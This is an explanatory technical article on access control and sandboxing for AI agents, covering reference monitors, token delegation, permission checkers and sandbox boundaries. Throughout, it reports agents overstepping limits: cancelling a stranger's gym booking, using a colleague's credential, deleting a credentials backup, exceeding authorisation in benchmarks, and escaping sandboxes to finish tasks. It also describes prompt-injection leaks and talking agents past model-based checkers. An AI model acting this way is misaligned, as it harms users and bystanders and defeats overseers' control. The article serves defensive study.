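# Sandboxing AI agents and authorising their access: containing mistakes and verifying the runtime

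## Deciding access and containing mistakes: the two controls

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running a command, editing a file or calling an online service. Two controls limit what an agent can do to the systems around it. Access control determines whether a request may go ahead. A sandbox is an execution environment that restricts what a running program can see, change, consume and contact, which limits the damage from errors, manipulation or hostile code. Computer scientists worked out the main ideas behind both controls in the early 1970s, when people with different clearances began to share one machine, and the vocabulary of that period still fits agents rather well.

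### How an agent acts

A language model produces text, which by itself changes nothing on a computer. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured block containing the tool's name and the arguments. Ordinary software reads the block, performs the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and sends the output back to the model. The model may then propose another operation, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence. Some tools, such as web search, run on the laboratory's own servers, but even then the model only proposes the operation and separate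 software executes it.

A tool call is one action that the model proposes and other software carries out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition, in which an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Control is possible because the model only proposes actions, and other software executes them. A check in that software works whether or not the model follows its instructions. A developer can also write "never delete files" into the agent's instructions, but Pirch and colleagues point out that such guidance works only through the model, so text that arrives later in the conversation can override it.

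### The access decision

An access decision grants or denies a principal's request to perform an action on a resource under given conditions. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, describes these four elements. The principal is the agent, user or service in whose name the request is made. The action might be to read, write, approve or execute. The resource might be a dataset or a service, and the conditions can include the time of day, a risk score or the sensitivity of the data.

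Cedar, a language and engine for access policies, builds each request from the same four parts, and its documentation shows how the engine uses them to decide. In one example, a policy permits Jane to do anything with a certain holiday photo, while another forbids everyone but the owner to view photos tagged "Private". The photo has that tag and belongs to Kevin. When Jane asks to view it, both policies apply, and the engine denies the request because any matching prohibition overrides every permission. It would also have denied the request if no policy had matched.

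An access decision is of little use if a program can bypass it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed this problem for the US Air Force. Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write and run arbitrary programs, whereas the main defence until then had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. An agent with a command line is in much the same position as that user, whether or not anyone intends harm.

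The panel's answer was the reference monitor: the idea that every reference by any program to any other program, data or device undergoes a check against a list of authorised references. One can draw the list as a matrix, with users and programs as the rows, files and devices as the columns, and permitted operations in the cells. The hardware and software that implement the idea must meet three requirements:

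1. No program under its control can tamper with it.
2. Every reference goes through it, without exception.
3. It is small enough for analysis and testing that one can know to be complete.

Anderson tested a Honeywell system of the day against these requirements. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would. But programs had to call the supervisor, the core of the operating system, for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the register's check suspended, which broke the second requirement. Counting the supervisor itself as the checking mechanism would break the third, because the mechanism would then be 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long.

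Such a component is now called an enforcement point. Every request must pass through it, and it applies the access decision. New software can still fail the old requirements. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents and found that all four enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who subverts that code is then well placed to subvert the enforcement too. As Anderson acknowledged, the reference monitor also depends on reliable identification of every user, protected communication lines and working hardware, among other things.

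Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described protection as a wall around each object with a guard at its door. Three of their eight design principles matter most here. Complete mediation means that the guard checks every access to every object, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal operation. It also makes stored answers suspect, because a system that saved an earlier "yes" will keep allowing access even if the owner withdraws permission halfway through an agent's task. Least privilege means that every program and user operates with the fewest privileges the job requires.

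Their third principle, fail-safe defaults, bases access on permission rather than exclusion because this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. If a list of prohibitions contains an error, it tends to let through something that should be blocked, and nobody notices in normal use because nobody is trying to do what is forbidden. An allowlist applies this principle by permitting only what it lists.

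### The sandbox

Access control starts from a request, while a sandbox assumes that a program is already running and may do anything its surroundings allow. AI Engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation*, a technical guide, stresses that a sandbox does not prove code is safe, and that calling code "untrusted" is an assumption about the code, not a judgement of its author. Generated code, downloaded packages and ordinary buggy software can all get the same treatment.

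The blast radius is everything that could be harmed if the agent or its code behaves as badly as its environment allows. It can be far larger than the task suggests. The guide gives the example of a generated program that reads one spreadsheet file and writes one summary. Installing the packages it needs can execute code before the program itself starts, a writable directory shared with the host machine exposes real files, credentials inherited from the parent process give access to remote services, and runaway child processes can exhaust the machine's resources. A sandbox might, for example, limit the program to reading that file and exporting the summary, within set memory and time limits and without network access.

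Such a limit holds only if certain hardware and software components work correctly. Together, these components form the trusted computing base, and which ones it includes depends on the type of sandbox. A container shares its host's operating-system kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can undo the limit. A virtual machine brings its own kernel, but the software that runs the virtual machine must also be trusted. Anderson's third requirement applies here because a larger trusted base is harder to check.

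### The confinement problem

Good access control does not remove the need for containment, because a program can still do harm with data it is allowed to read. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a service, a program written by somebody else, on the customer's own data. The service reads only what the customer gives it. But "even when all unauthorized access has been prevented", the service may do its job badly or pass the data to the service's owner. A leak is harder to notice because it generally leaves no sign, whereas bad work leaves wrong outputs that the customer can point to.

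Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and described three ways a program can leak information. It can write to storage that an outsider later reads. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. Or it can use a covert channel, one that nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed.

The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson considered this impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. His weaker rule allows calls to other programs if each is either trusted or also confined. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it, which makes it part of the trusted computing base. The caller should determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels. An easier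 option is to limit how much information the channels can carry and accept some leakage.

It is hard to stop an agent from leaking information through a channel it is allowed to use. Suppose an agent may read a private repository and publish text for reviewers outside the team. Somebody plants an instruction in a document that the agent reads, and the agent copies a confidential passage into the published text. An access check that considers each request separately would allow this, because the agent had permission both to read and to publish. A sandbox can block all other destinations, but it must leave this one open because the task needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder called the missing control "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who must see a client's income but must not pass it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975 they found such mechanisms rare and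 incomplete.

### One library upgrade, from request to teardown

From here on, the example is a hypothetical task in which a developer asks a coding agent to upgrade one library in a repository, run the tests and open a pull request (a proposed change that people review before it enters the main code). The events below follow the order of the lifecycle in AI Engineer's guide, with details added for this task.

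1. The developer submits the request. The principal is the agent, acting for this developer. The actions are to read the repository, push a new branch and open a pull request. The resource is this one repository, and a condition might be that the work ends within an hour.
2. An enforcement point applies the access decision. Policy permits those three actions and nothing else, so the agent may not merge its own change or alter the repository's settings. Only access control is at work here, since no code has run yet.
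3. The system issues a credential, short-lived and valid for this task alone. Ideally a trusted program outside the sandbox holds it and uses it on the agent's behalf.
4. A supervising program creates the sandbox. It selects the runtime image (the packaged file system and start settings), and with it the packages already installed, then mounts a copy of the repository, sets the rights of the processes and attaches a network policy. The Open Container Initiative, which sets standards for containers, separates creation from start for good reason: the settings must be in force before the program runs, and a failure to apply them must prevent creation rather than yield a weaker sandbox.
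5. Execution begins. The model proposes commands to change the version number, install the new version and run the tests. Installation may run scripts that the library's authors wrote, and the tests execute the library's code, most of which neither the developer nor the model has read. The access decision said nothing about what those scripts may do. At this point the sandbox carries most of the weight.
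6. The work takes effect outside the sandbox. The agent pushes its branch and opens the pull request, and both controls act on the same event. The network policy determines whether a connection to the code-hosting service can open at all, and the service then checks whether the credential covers this operation on this repository.
7. The supervising program destroys the sandbox with its temporary files, and the credential expires. The pull request survives, as does the log. Teardown answers another of Lampson's conditions, that a confined program must keep no memory from one call to the next; a sandbox that goes straight on to another customer's task would violate it.

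If the new version of the library is malicious, the decision at step 2 is still correct, and the harm depends on what the sandbox exposes at step 5. If instead the library is harmless but the policy lets the agent write to every repository in the company, the agent can edit the wrong one by mistake. The sandbox will let the traffic through because it goes to a permitted destination.

In a July post on agent security, CoSAI (2026) describes a real incident close to the second case. A consumer agent that was booking a gym class cancelled a stranger's reservation. The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, and the service did not check whose reservation it was cancelling. CoSAI judges that no isolation boundary would have prevented this, because the permission covered an operation but did not specify whose reservation the agent could act on.

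### Where the controls overlap

The two controls overlap more than these cases suggest, because a sandbox also enforces access rules. When the library's installation script tries to open a file for writing, the operating system checks the identity of the process, the directories visible to it and the policy in force, then allows or refuses the request. The process is the principal, opening for writing is the action, and the file is the resource. The mechanism that makes this check is a reference monitor by Anderson's definition. Pirch and colleagues base their whole analysis on the resemblance between an agent system and an operating system: the model takes the place of the user, tools take the place of system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel), and the software that executes the tools takes the place of the kernel. Access rules can also contain mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder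 recommended least privilege primarily because it limits the damage from an accident or error, which is also the purpose of a sandbox.

According to CoSAI, sandboxing governs whether an agent can reach a resource, while authority governs what it may do once there. This distinction works well for the gym but less well for a directory that a sandbox mounts as read-only, because the sandbox then restricts what the agent can do as well as what it can reach.

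The two controls can be distinguished more reliably by what they determine, the level of detail at which they work and when they apply. An access decision determines whether a particular principal may perform a particular action on a particular resource. The sandbox limits how far a process and everything it starts can reach, whatever they attempt. An access policy can refer to pull requests and reservations, and to who owns them. The operating system handles files, processes and connections, so it normally cannot distinguish an encrypted request to open a pull request from an encrypted request to delete a branch on the same service. It does, however, register the many file operations involved in "run the tests", which the access policy treats as one action. An access decision comes before an action, and each action gets a new decision if mediation is complete. The supervising program sets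 the sandbox's limits before the first command runs, and they have to hold until teardown, including against code that nobody foresaw when the request was approved.

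## How an access decision for an agent is made and where it falls short

An access decision for an agent begins with an instruction in ordinary language, such as "Upgrade this library and open a pull request". A colleague would understand this, but a code-hosting service cannot check a request against it. The service can check an account, an operation, a repository and a time, so somebody has to translate the instruction into those terms. Many failures of access control for agents start with this translation. Older software rarely had this problem. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) points out that clicking a button or submitting a form gave a clear and auditable sign of what the user wanted.

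### From the instruction to a credential

Before deciding on any request for the library upgrade, the code-hosting service must identify which agent is calling, which person the agent is acting for and what that person agreed to. CoSAI therefore distinguishes an agent's own rights, which it has whoever it is working for, from delegated rights, which it exercises on somebody's behalf. For example, the agent might have its own right to read the company's coding guidelines, while its right to push a branch comes from the developer.

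Delegation usually works through OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application, here the agent, sends the developer to an authorisation server, where the developer signs in and agrees to a list of permissions called scopes. The server then issues an access token, a credential with an expiry time, which the agent attaches to each request. South recommends leaving authorisation decisions to such a server instead of building separate logic into each tool, so that a company can manage its agents' permissions in one place.

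An agent could also use a copy of the developer's own credential, which is called impersonation. The service could then identify only the developer, and its log could not show whether a person or a program had deleted a branch. CoSAI prefers tokens that carry both identities, with the developer as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor". If the agent has to call a further service, it can use OAuth's token exchange to obtain another token for that service. The new token preserves both identities and can carry fewer rights. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token describe a concrete operation, such as opening a pull request in one named repository, whereas a plain scope might cover writing to repositories in general.

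Delegated authority may only narrow as it passes from one party to the next, a rule known as attenuation. If D is the set of operations the developer may perform, A the set that the developer passes to the agent, and B the set that the agent passes to a sub-agent, the rule requires

B ⊆ A ⊆ D.

No sub-agent can then do anything that the developer could not. CoSAI adds that an organisation should cap the number of delegation hops, and that revoking a delegation should cancel every later delegation that depends on it. In October 2025, however, South warned that agents were starting sub-agents without any clear mechanism for narrowing the sub-agents' scope.

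A capability token is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits stated operations on it, so the service does not have to look up its holder in a separate list. An agent can narrow the access it delegates by giving a sub-agent a token for reading and keeping the token for writing. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a system for authorising agents' tool calls, cites the Agent Identity Protocol as one design of this kind. Its tokens combine identity, narrowed delegation and a record of where the authority came from. However, anyone who obtains a simple capability token can use it, so some systems keep credentials outside the sandbox, in a proxy that attaches them to requests, or issue them only to a sandbox that has passed verification.

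### The check on each call

A token limits what an agent can do while the token is valid, but each call still needs its own access decision. Under role-based rules, an administrator assigns permissions to roles and roles to principals. An agent with the role of "maintainer" could push to every repository the role covers for as long as it holds the role. Attribute-based rules compare properties of the principal, the action, the resource and the circumstances at the time of the request. They can require, for example, that the repository in the request is the one in the task and that the hour has not run out. CoSAI recommends attribute-based rules for highly autonomous agents because an agent's task and level of risk can change during a session.

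A policy for the library upgrade might look like this, in a simplified notation:

```
task:       upgrade one library in company/billing
principal:  coding agent, acting for the developer
expires:    60 minutes after issue

permit:     read   company/billing
permit:     push   company/billing, new branches named upgrade/*
permit:     open   pull request in company/billing

forbid:     merge  any pull request
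forbid:     change settings of any repository

otherwise:  deny
```

Twenty minutes into the task, the agent asks to push a new branch called upgrade/parser-4 to company/billing. The principal matches, the hour has not run out, and the action, repository and branch name all fit the second permission. No prohibition applies, so the enforcement point lets the call through. The code-hosting service then checks the token and accepts the branch.

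Five minutes later the agent notices that a second repository, company/reports, uses the same library, and it asks to push the upgrade there too. The principal and the time still match, but no permission covers that repository, so the last line applies and the enforcement point refuses the request. The developer may well have the right to push to company/reports but did not delegate it, so that right belongs to D but not to A. A role-based rule would have allowed the push if the agent's role covered both repositories.

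The agent receives the refusal as a message and can then tell the developer about the second repository or try another way. CoSAI wants every intermediate service, and the resource itself, to repeat the check. If only the first gateway applied the policy, a program that obtained the token and bypassed the gateway would be limited only by the token's scope.

### Grants that are too coarse

The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation could do so because the last check in the chain lacked a condition. ABC News reported the Australian case on 10 August 2026. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the national cyber-security agency, the assistant also reserved classes further ahead than the rules permitted, and the stranger lost a place on a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents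 expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the user had asked to move up the waiting list, and that the assistant discovered there was no ownership check and exploited its absence.

Attenuation alone would not have helped here. The customer's own account could already cancel anybody's place, so D was already too large, and an agent with the same permissions stayed within it. The user could have delegated less, such as permission to book and join waiting lists but not to cancel, if the service had offered that choice. Fixing the service would be more reliable, because it records who owns each reservation and could compare owners as Cedar's holiday-photo policy does.

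### Grants that outlast their purpose

Permission can be limited to the right resources and still last too long. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies permissions that an agent needs for one part of a task but keeps for the rest of it. In the paper's main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting over from one source file to another. It needs access to the second file only while it makes that change, but a fixed allowlist would give it access for the whole run.

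Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, is a reference monitor that issues revocable permissions, a form of capability token. It follows a written task contract that lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, which events end those later permissions, and what remains off limits throughout. When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO looks for a matching rule in the contract. If it finds one, it issues a handle, an opaque reference valid only for that file, the stated operations and the current episode. The agent then uses the handle in a separate call to read or edit the file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any later attempt to use it. Only a trusted event, such as a test run that the monitor itself launched, can end the permission. The model cannot end it by writing that the subtask is complete.

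To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the same tasks and made the same decisions up to the point of withdrawal. After that, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed them. In a separate audit of attempted writes with expired permissions, PORTICO blocked all six forbidden changes, and the other version allowed them. These are small tests of whether the mechanism works, and the comparison version had no way to reject the attempts. They do not measure how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

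In another comparison, Santos-Grueiro kept the same rules in force but left a broad range of operations visible to the model. No forbidden operation took place, but the number of blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84 over four episodes. Hiding an expired permission makes it unusable and apparently also saves the agent some futile planning.

PORTICO's guarantees depend on every tool call passing through the monitor and on a catalogue that correctly maps each call to its resources and effects. The mapping is difficult for shell commands, and PORTICO denies those it cannot classify unless somebody approves them. The monitor also has to check permission again immediately before a call takes effect. Otherwise, withdrawing a permission stops later calls but not one already under way.

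Ordinary access tokens address the same problem by expiring. The policy for the library upgrade lets the agent push branches for the full hour, even if the pull request is ready after twenty minutes. A shorter limit would reduce the time the agent keeps access it no longer needs, but might interrupt a slow test run. South notes that tokens can expire before a long task ends, so systems need a way to renew them that still respects least privilege. Renewing them on a timer, without checking whether the subtask is still open, would recreate the lingering authority that PORTICO removes.

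### Borrowed authority

Norm Hardy described a different failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler was a deputy acting with both its own authority and the user's, and a file name did not show which applied. A capability removes this ambiguity because the user must pass a reference that carries permission to write to the file, and users cannot pass on a permission they lack.

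An agent that serves a whole company through one powerful account has the same problem as the compiler. A developer without access to the production database can ask the agent to make a change there, and the request will reach the database under the agent's account alone. If the token names both the developer and the agent, the database can require that both have permission. Even then, malicious text in a document can direct the agent to misuse rights that the developer did delegate. South also found no popular protocol for an agent that works for several people with different permissions in the same conversation.

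The problem also arises between agents, because one with few rights can send its request through another with more. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes one response, a system called SEAgent. SEAgent tracks interactions among agents and tools as a graph of information flows, and applies both attribute-based and mandatory rules.

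Agents sometimes gain access by using someone else's credential. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model continue each one by writing the user's messages and the results of tool calls. In one scenario, the service rejected the agent's credential while a colleague's valid credential lay in a nearby file. Each of the three models tested used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of 100 sessions. A service has no obvious reason to refuse such a credential, and even if its access policy is sound, it applies that policy to the colleague instead of the agent.

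### Permitted actions that nobody wanted

A request can pass every check on principal, action, resource and time and still lead to an action the user did not want. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup with the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when running Sonnet 4.6. The task involved deleting files in that directory, and permission to do so would also have covered the backup.

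Qu and colleagues measured how much such behaviour depends on the wording of the request. They wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had consented to. They used fixed rules rather than a model to check whether the agent had performed any of the out-of-scope actions listed in advance. When they removed the statement, the share of Claude Code runs with such an action rose from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

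The 17-point rise is probably near the upper end of the effect. The 76 scenarios were a hand-picked pilot set. In a larger set of 500, which also varied the style of the request, the number of distracting files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points. A person who rechecked 50 runs found no overreach that the rules had missed, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

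The software around the model mattered more than the choice of model. On the larger set, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source agent that asks before it continues. Qu and colleagues disabled the agents' permission gates for the tests, so the rates include attempts that a check might have blocked.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) published a broader benchmark in October in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and used them to create 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to law. Each task has a contract that specifies the user's instruction, the completion criteria and the actions that would exceed the user's authorisation. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the fix but also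 posts sensitive code to the forum through the user's account. The researchers deliberately left such actions technically possible in the test environment.

Four models, each run at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent frameworks, produced 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of them, with rates ranging from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Runs in which the agent completed its task were about as likely as the rest to contain an unauthorised action (19.1%). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to exceed their authorisation more often than malicious instructions did (23.5% compared with 17.6%), which suggests that defences against attackers address only part of the problem.

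Zhang and colleagues count only the actions listed in each contract, so they may miss others. The model that judged the runs agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100. More importantly, the tasks are based on known failures, so the rate of one in five does not describe everyday use. Lim and Neo started from ordinary coding sessions and found much milder behaviour, even though they steered each session towards a temptation. On a scale of overreach from 1 to 10, three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven in ten sessions received the lowest score.

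Access-control research has so far offered little against these failures. None of the access-control papers in Rashidi's survey addresses harmless-looking actions that the user did not request. A policy can protect the credentials backup only if whoever wrote the policy thought of the backup.

### Approval by people and by models

With a permission prompt, a person makes the access decision. The agent proposes a call, and the surrounding software holds it until the user grants or refuses it. The advantage is that users know what they meant, including things they never wrote down. CoSAI recommends human approval for high-impact or irreversible actions, and ASD gave similar advice after the gym case.

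People tire of approving requests, however. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users approved out of habit or considered each request and found it reasonable. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to have moved from checking each step to monitoring the agent's overall progress, which works only if they notice when the agent goes wrong. South expects the burden of approval to grow as agents multiply and users face thousands of requests.

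One remedy is to ask the user less often. Approval prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox in which most actions needed no approval. Another is for the agent to ask when it is unsure. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The association held after adjustment for model, framework, effort and field, but the agents chose when to ask, so consulting the user may not have caused the difference. The user was also simulated, so the answers were consistent and unaffected by fatigue.

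A third remedy is to have another model approve the agent's actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's "auto mode", which uses this approach, catches about 83% of overeager actions before they execute. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse results in November, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran three coding agents on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded what each product's checker decided. The checkers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 such actions.

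Much of the fault lay in the requests, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask the agent to remove old files from a range of tickets without saying that colleagues' files should stay. A more capable checker cannot supply a rule that nobody stated, and stronger models did not reduce the misses in Codex or Qwen Code. The misses did fall in Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block.

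Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, naming the environment, the owner and the component to which the permission applied. They submitted the same recorded actions to the checkers again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With stated scope | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
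| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentences came from the same reference answers that the researchers used for scoring, so the table shows how checkers perform when the user has stated every relevant rule, which few users will do. Still, both kinds of error fell, whereas a checker that had only become stricter would have blocked more legitimate work. When the three agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. This agrees with the result of Qu and colleagues, and a written scope looks like the easiest improvement available.

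### Decisions that the model cannot change

A model that approves actions can still be persuaded to approve one it should refuse. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) introduces the Open Agent Passport, which removes the model from the decision. The Passport intercepts each tool call, checks it against a fixed policy, and blocks the call if it cannot reach a decision. *aiAuthZ* cites a median delay of 53 milliseconds.

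The evidence comes from a public contest in which people tried to talk an agent into unauthorised actions for a $5,000 prize. Where the model was the main defence, they succeeded 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy enforced outside the model, none of 879 attempts succeeded. The follow-up paper *APort Vault* (2026) confirms that this zero covers only the contest's highest level, so the two success rates may not be directly comparable. Even so, hundreds of failed attempts by motivated attackers are good evidence that persuading the model is not enough to defeat an external check.

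Rashidi notes that the result assumes attackers cannot compromise the enforcement software. It is also little evidence about borrowed authority, because the Passport authenticates the agent and not the person behind each message. By design, the Passport does not defend against attacks in the content of a call, such as confidential text inside a message that the agent is allowed to send. The version in *Before the Tool Call* also lacked a formal treatment of delegation chains, and its process for referring doubtful calls to a person was specified but not implemented.

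According to Rashidi, every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author, and none deals with mistakes in the policy. PORTICO has the same weakness, since a contract that grants too much produces overly broad permissions.

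## What a sandbox limits after access is granted

The library upgrade can still go badly wrong even if its policy contains no mistakes and the code-hosting service answers every request correctly, because most of the work happens on the machine where the agent runs its commands, without involving the service.

The agent may get a command wrong, for example by deleting the folder above the one it meant to clear. Somebody may have manipulated the agent with an instruction hidden in the new version's release notes. The library may contain malicious code. Even when the agent and the code can both be trusted, a faulty test can loop forever and tie up the machine.

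A runaway program can exhaust a machine in several ways, so it needs several limits. AI Engineer lists processor time, memory, the number of processes, disk space and the number of files, among others, and capping one does little to limit the rest. For example, millions of tiny files can use up a file system's index while the disk still has room. A test that merely waits uses almost no processor time, so it also needs a limit on elapsed time. When that limit expires, the supervising program has to stop every process the test started, or some will keep running. A program can also exhaust resources outside the machine, as when thousands of small calls to an online service use up a quota that the whole company shares.

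Anthropic sorts the risks by cause into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. A limit in the environment works against all three. For example, a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, whatever the cause. Such limits are still needed as models improve, because Anthropic finds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around unwritten restrictions. Its own models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

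### Five kinds of boundary

A program can compute within its own memory, but it must make a system call to the kernel for nearly everything else, such as opening a file or sending data. Linux has about 340 system calls. Each is an entry point into tens of millions of lines of kernel code, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's comparison of the main techniques. A flaw in the code behind any of these calls may let a program escape the sandbox. The five common sandbox boundaries differ mainly in which software handles the calls.

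The lightest kind of sandbox is the process sandbox, in which the host's own kernel enforces extra rules on one process and everything it starts. A new process needs these rules because it inherits its parent's user identity and often its environment variables, open files and network connections. macOS has Seatbelt for this, and Linux has several tools, including bubblewrap and Landlock. A process sandbox starts quickly and needs no second operating system. However, its security depends on the entire host kernel and on the process starting without unwanted access. AI Engineer notes that Landlock, for example, does not revoke access to files the process had already opened.

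A container also changes what a group of processes can see. Linux namespaces give the group its own file tree, process list and network interfaces, and cgroups cap its use of memory and processor time. shayon.dev calls namespaces "visibility walls", because the processes still send their system calls to the kernel they share with the host. A filter can reject some of these calls, but the rest run the same kernel code as they would without it. The container also depends on the software that sets it up.

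Containers share their host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can break their isolation. Researchers disclosed one such Linux flaw, nicknamed Copy Fail, on 29 April 2026. It affected kernels going back to about 2017. UCLA's *Linux kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability copy fail* warned that a compromised container could escape to its host. Docker, which makes container software, said that most Linux distributions had no fix ready at the time and that its own first mitigation broke 32-bit programs.

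An application kernel is a second kernel between the program and the host. In the open-source system gVisor, this kernel is an ordinary program called the Sentry, which handles system calls with its own code and never passes one through. For example, when a program requests its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without calling the host. For requests that need the host's help, the Sentry makes its own calls from a restricted set of about 70, and a companion process handles access to files. An attacker would have to break both the Sentry and the host kernel, and gVisor's developers stress that the two share no code.

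This arrangement slows programs that read and write a lot, and programs cannot use kernel features that the Sentry lacks. gVisor's *Security Model* leaves defence against hardware attacks and resource exhaustion to the host, and network policy to separate controls. gVisor also cannot help if a fault in the software that launches containers causes a container to start without gVisor.

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. It relies on two pieces of host software, a hypervisor (KVM on Linux) that manages the processor's virtualization features and a monitor program that supplies virtual disks, network cards and other devices. A microVM is a virtual machine with a much smaller monitor. *Firecracker* describes a microVM system that keeps KVM but replaces QEMU, a general-purpose monitor with more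 than 1.4 million lines of code, with a minimal one.

Copy Fail did not affect gVisor or Firecracker sandboxes, according to the security company Bugcrowd, because they do not share the host's kernel with the code inside. By early July, however, administrators were dealing with Januscape, a 16-year-old flaw in KVM itself that allowed an attacker to leave a virtual machine and run code on the host. According to University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, the attacker needs administrator rights inside the virtual machine, and the host must allow its guests to run virtual machines of their own. Agents often have such rights, and Docker gives them full control inside its microVM sandboxes. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known attacks outside research.

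Specialists disagree about how gVisor and virtual machines compare. shayon.dev ranks the microVM above gVisor because hardware enforces its boundary. gVisor's developers argue that virtualization hardware alone does not make a system more secure, since the code that imitates devices can be more complex than a simple system call. Each of the two 2026 flaws fits one of these views. A separate kernel protected virtual machines from Copy Fail, but Januscape made it possible to escape them through the hypervisor on hosts with a particular setting.

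WebAssembly removes system calls altogether. A compiler translates the program into a portable instruction format, and a runtime executes it while keeping every memory access within bounds. The program can call only the outside functions the host supplies. WASI defines a standard set of these functions, and its *Security* documentation explains that a program without a file function cannot read files, even if the user running it could. Wasmtime's *Security*, which documents one runtime, adds that programs cannot access the memory that holds their return addresses, which rules out a classic way of hijacking software.

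These limits depend on a correct runtime and carefully chosen supplied functions. In April 2026 Wasmtime's developers published 12 security advisories at once, three times their total for 2025, and two described critical flaws that could let a program escape the sandbox. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the team found 11 of the 12 with tools based on language models. One of the critical flaws was in a part of the compiler that researchers had formally verified, but nobody had updated their mathematical model after a later change to the code. Once the team updated the model, verification detected the flaw.

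WebAssembly is a poor fit for the library upgrade because installers and test suites usually expect a full operating system with a shell and many small programs. shayon.dev considers a container with a system-call filter probably adequate for code that somebody has written and reviewed, and recommends gVisor or a microVM for untrusted code on shared servers. It accepts a process sandbox on a developer's own laptop, assuming that the agent may be careless but will not attack the kernel. That assumption is reasonable for many agents but weaker for the library's installation script, which runs in the same sandbox.

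### How much harm remains possible

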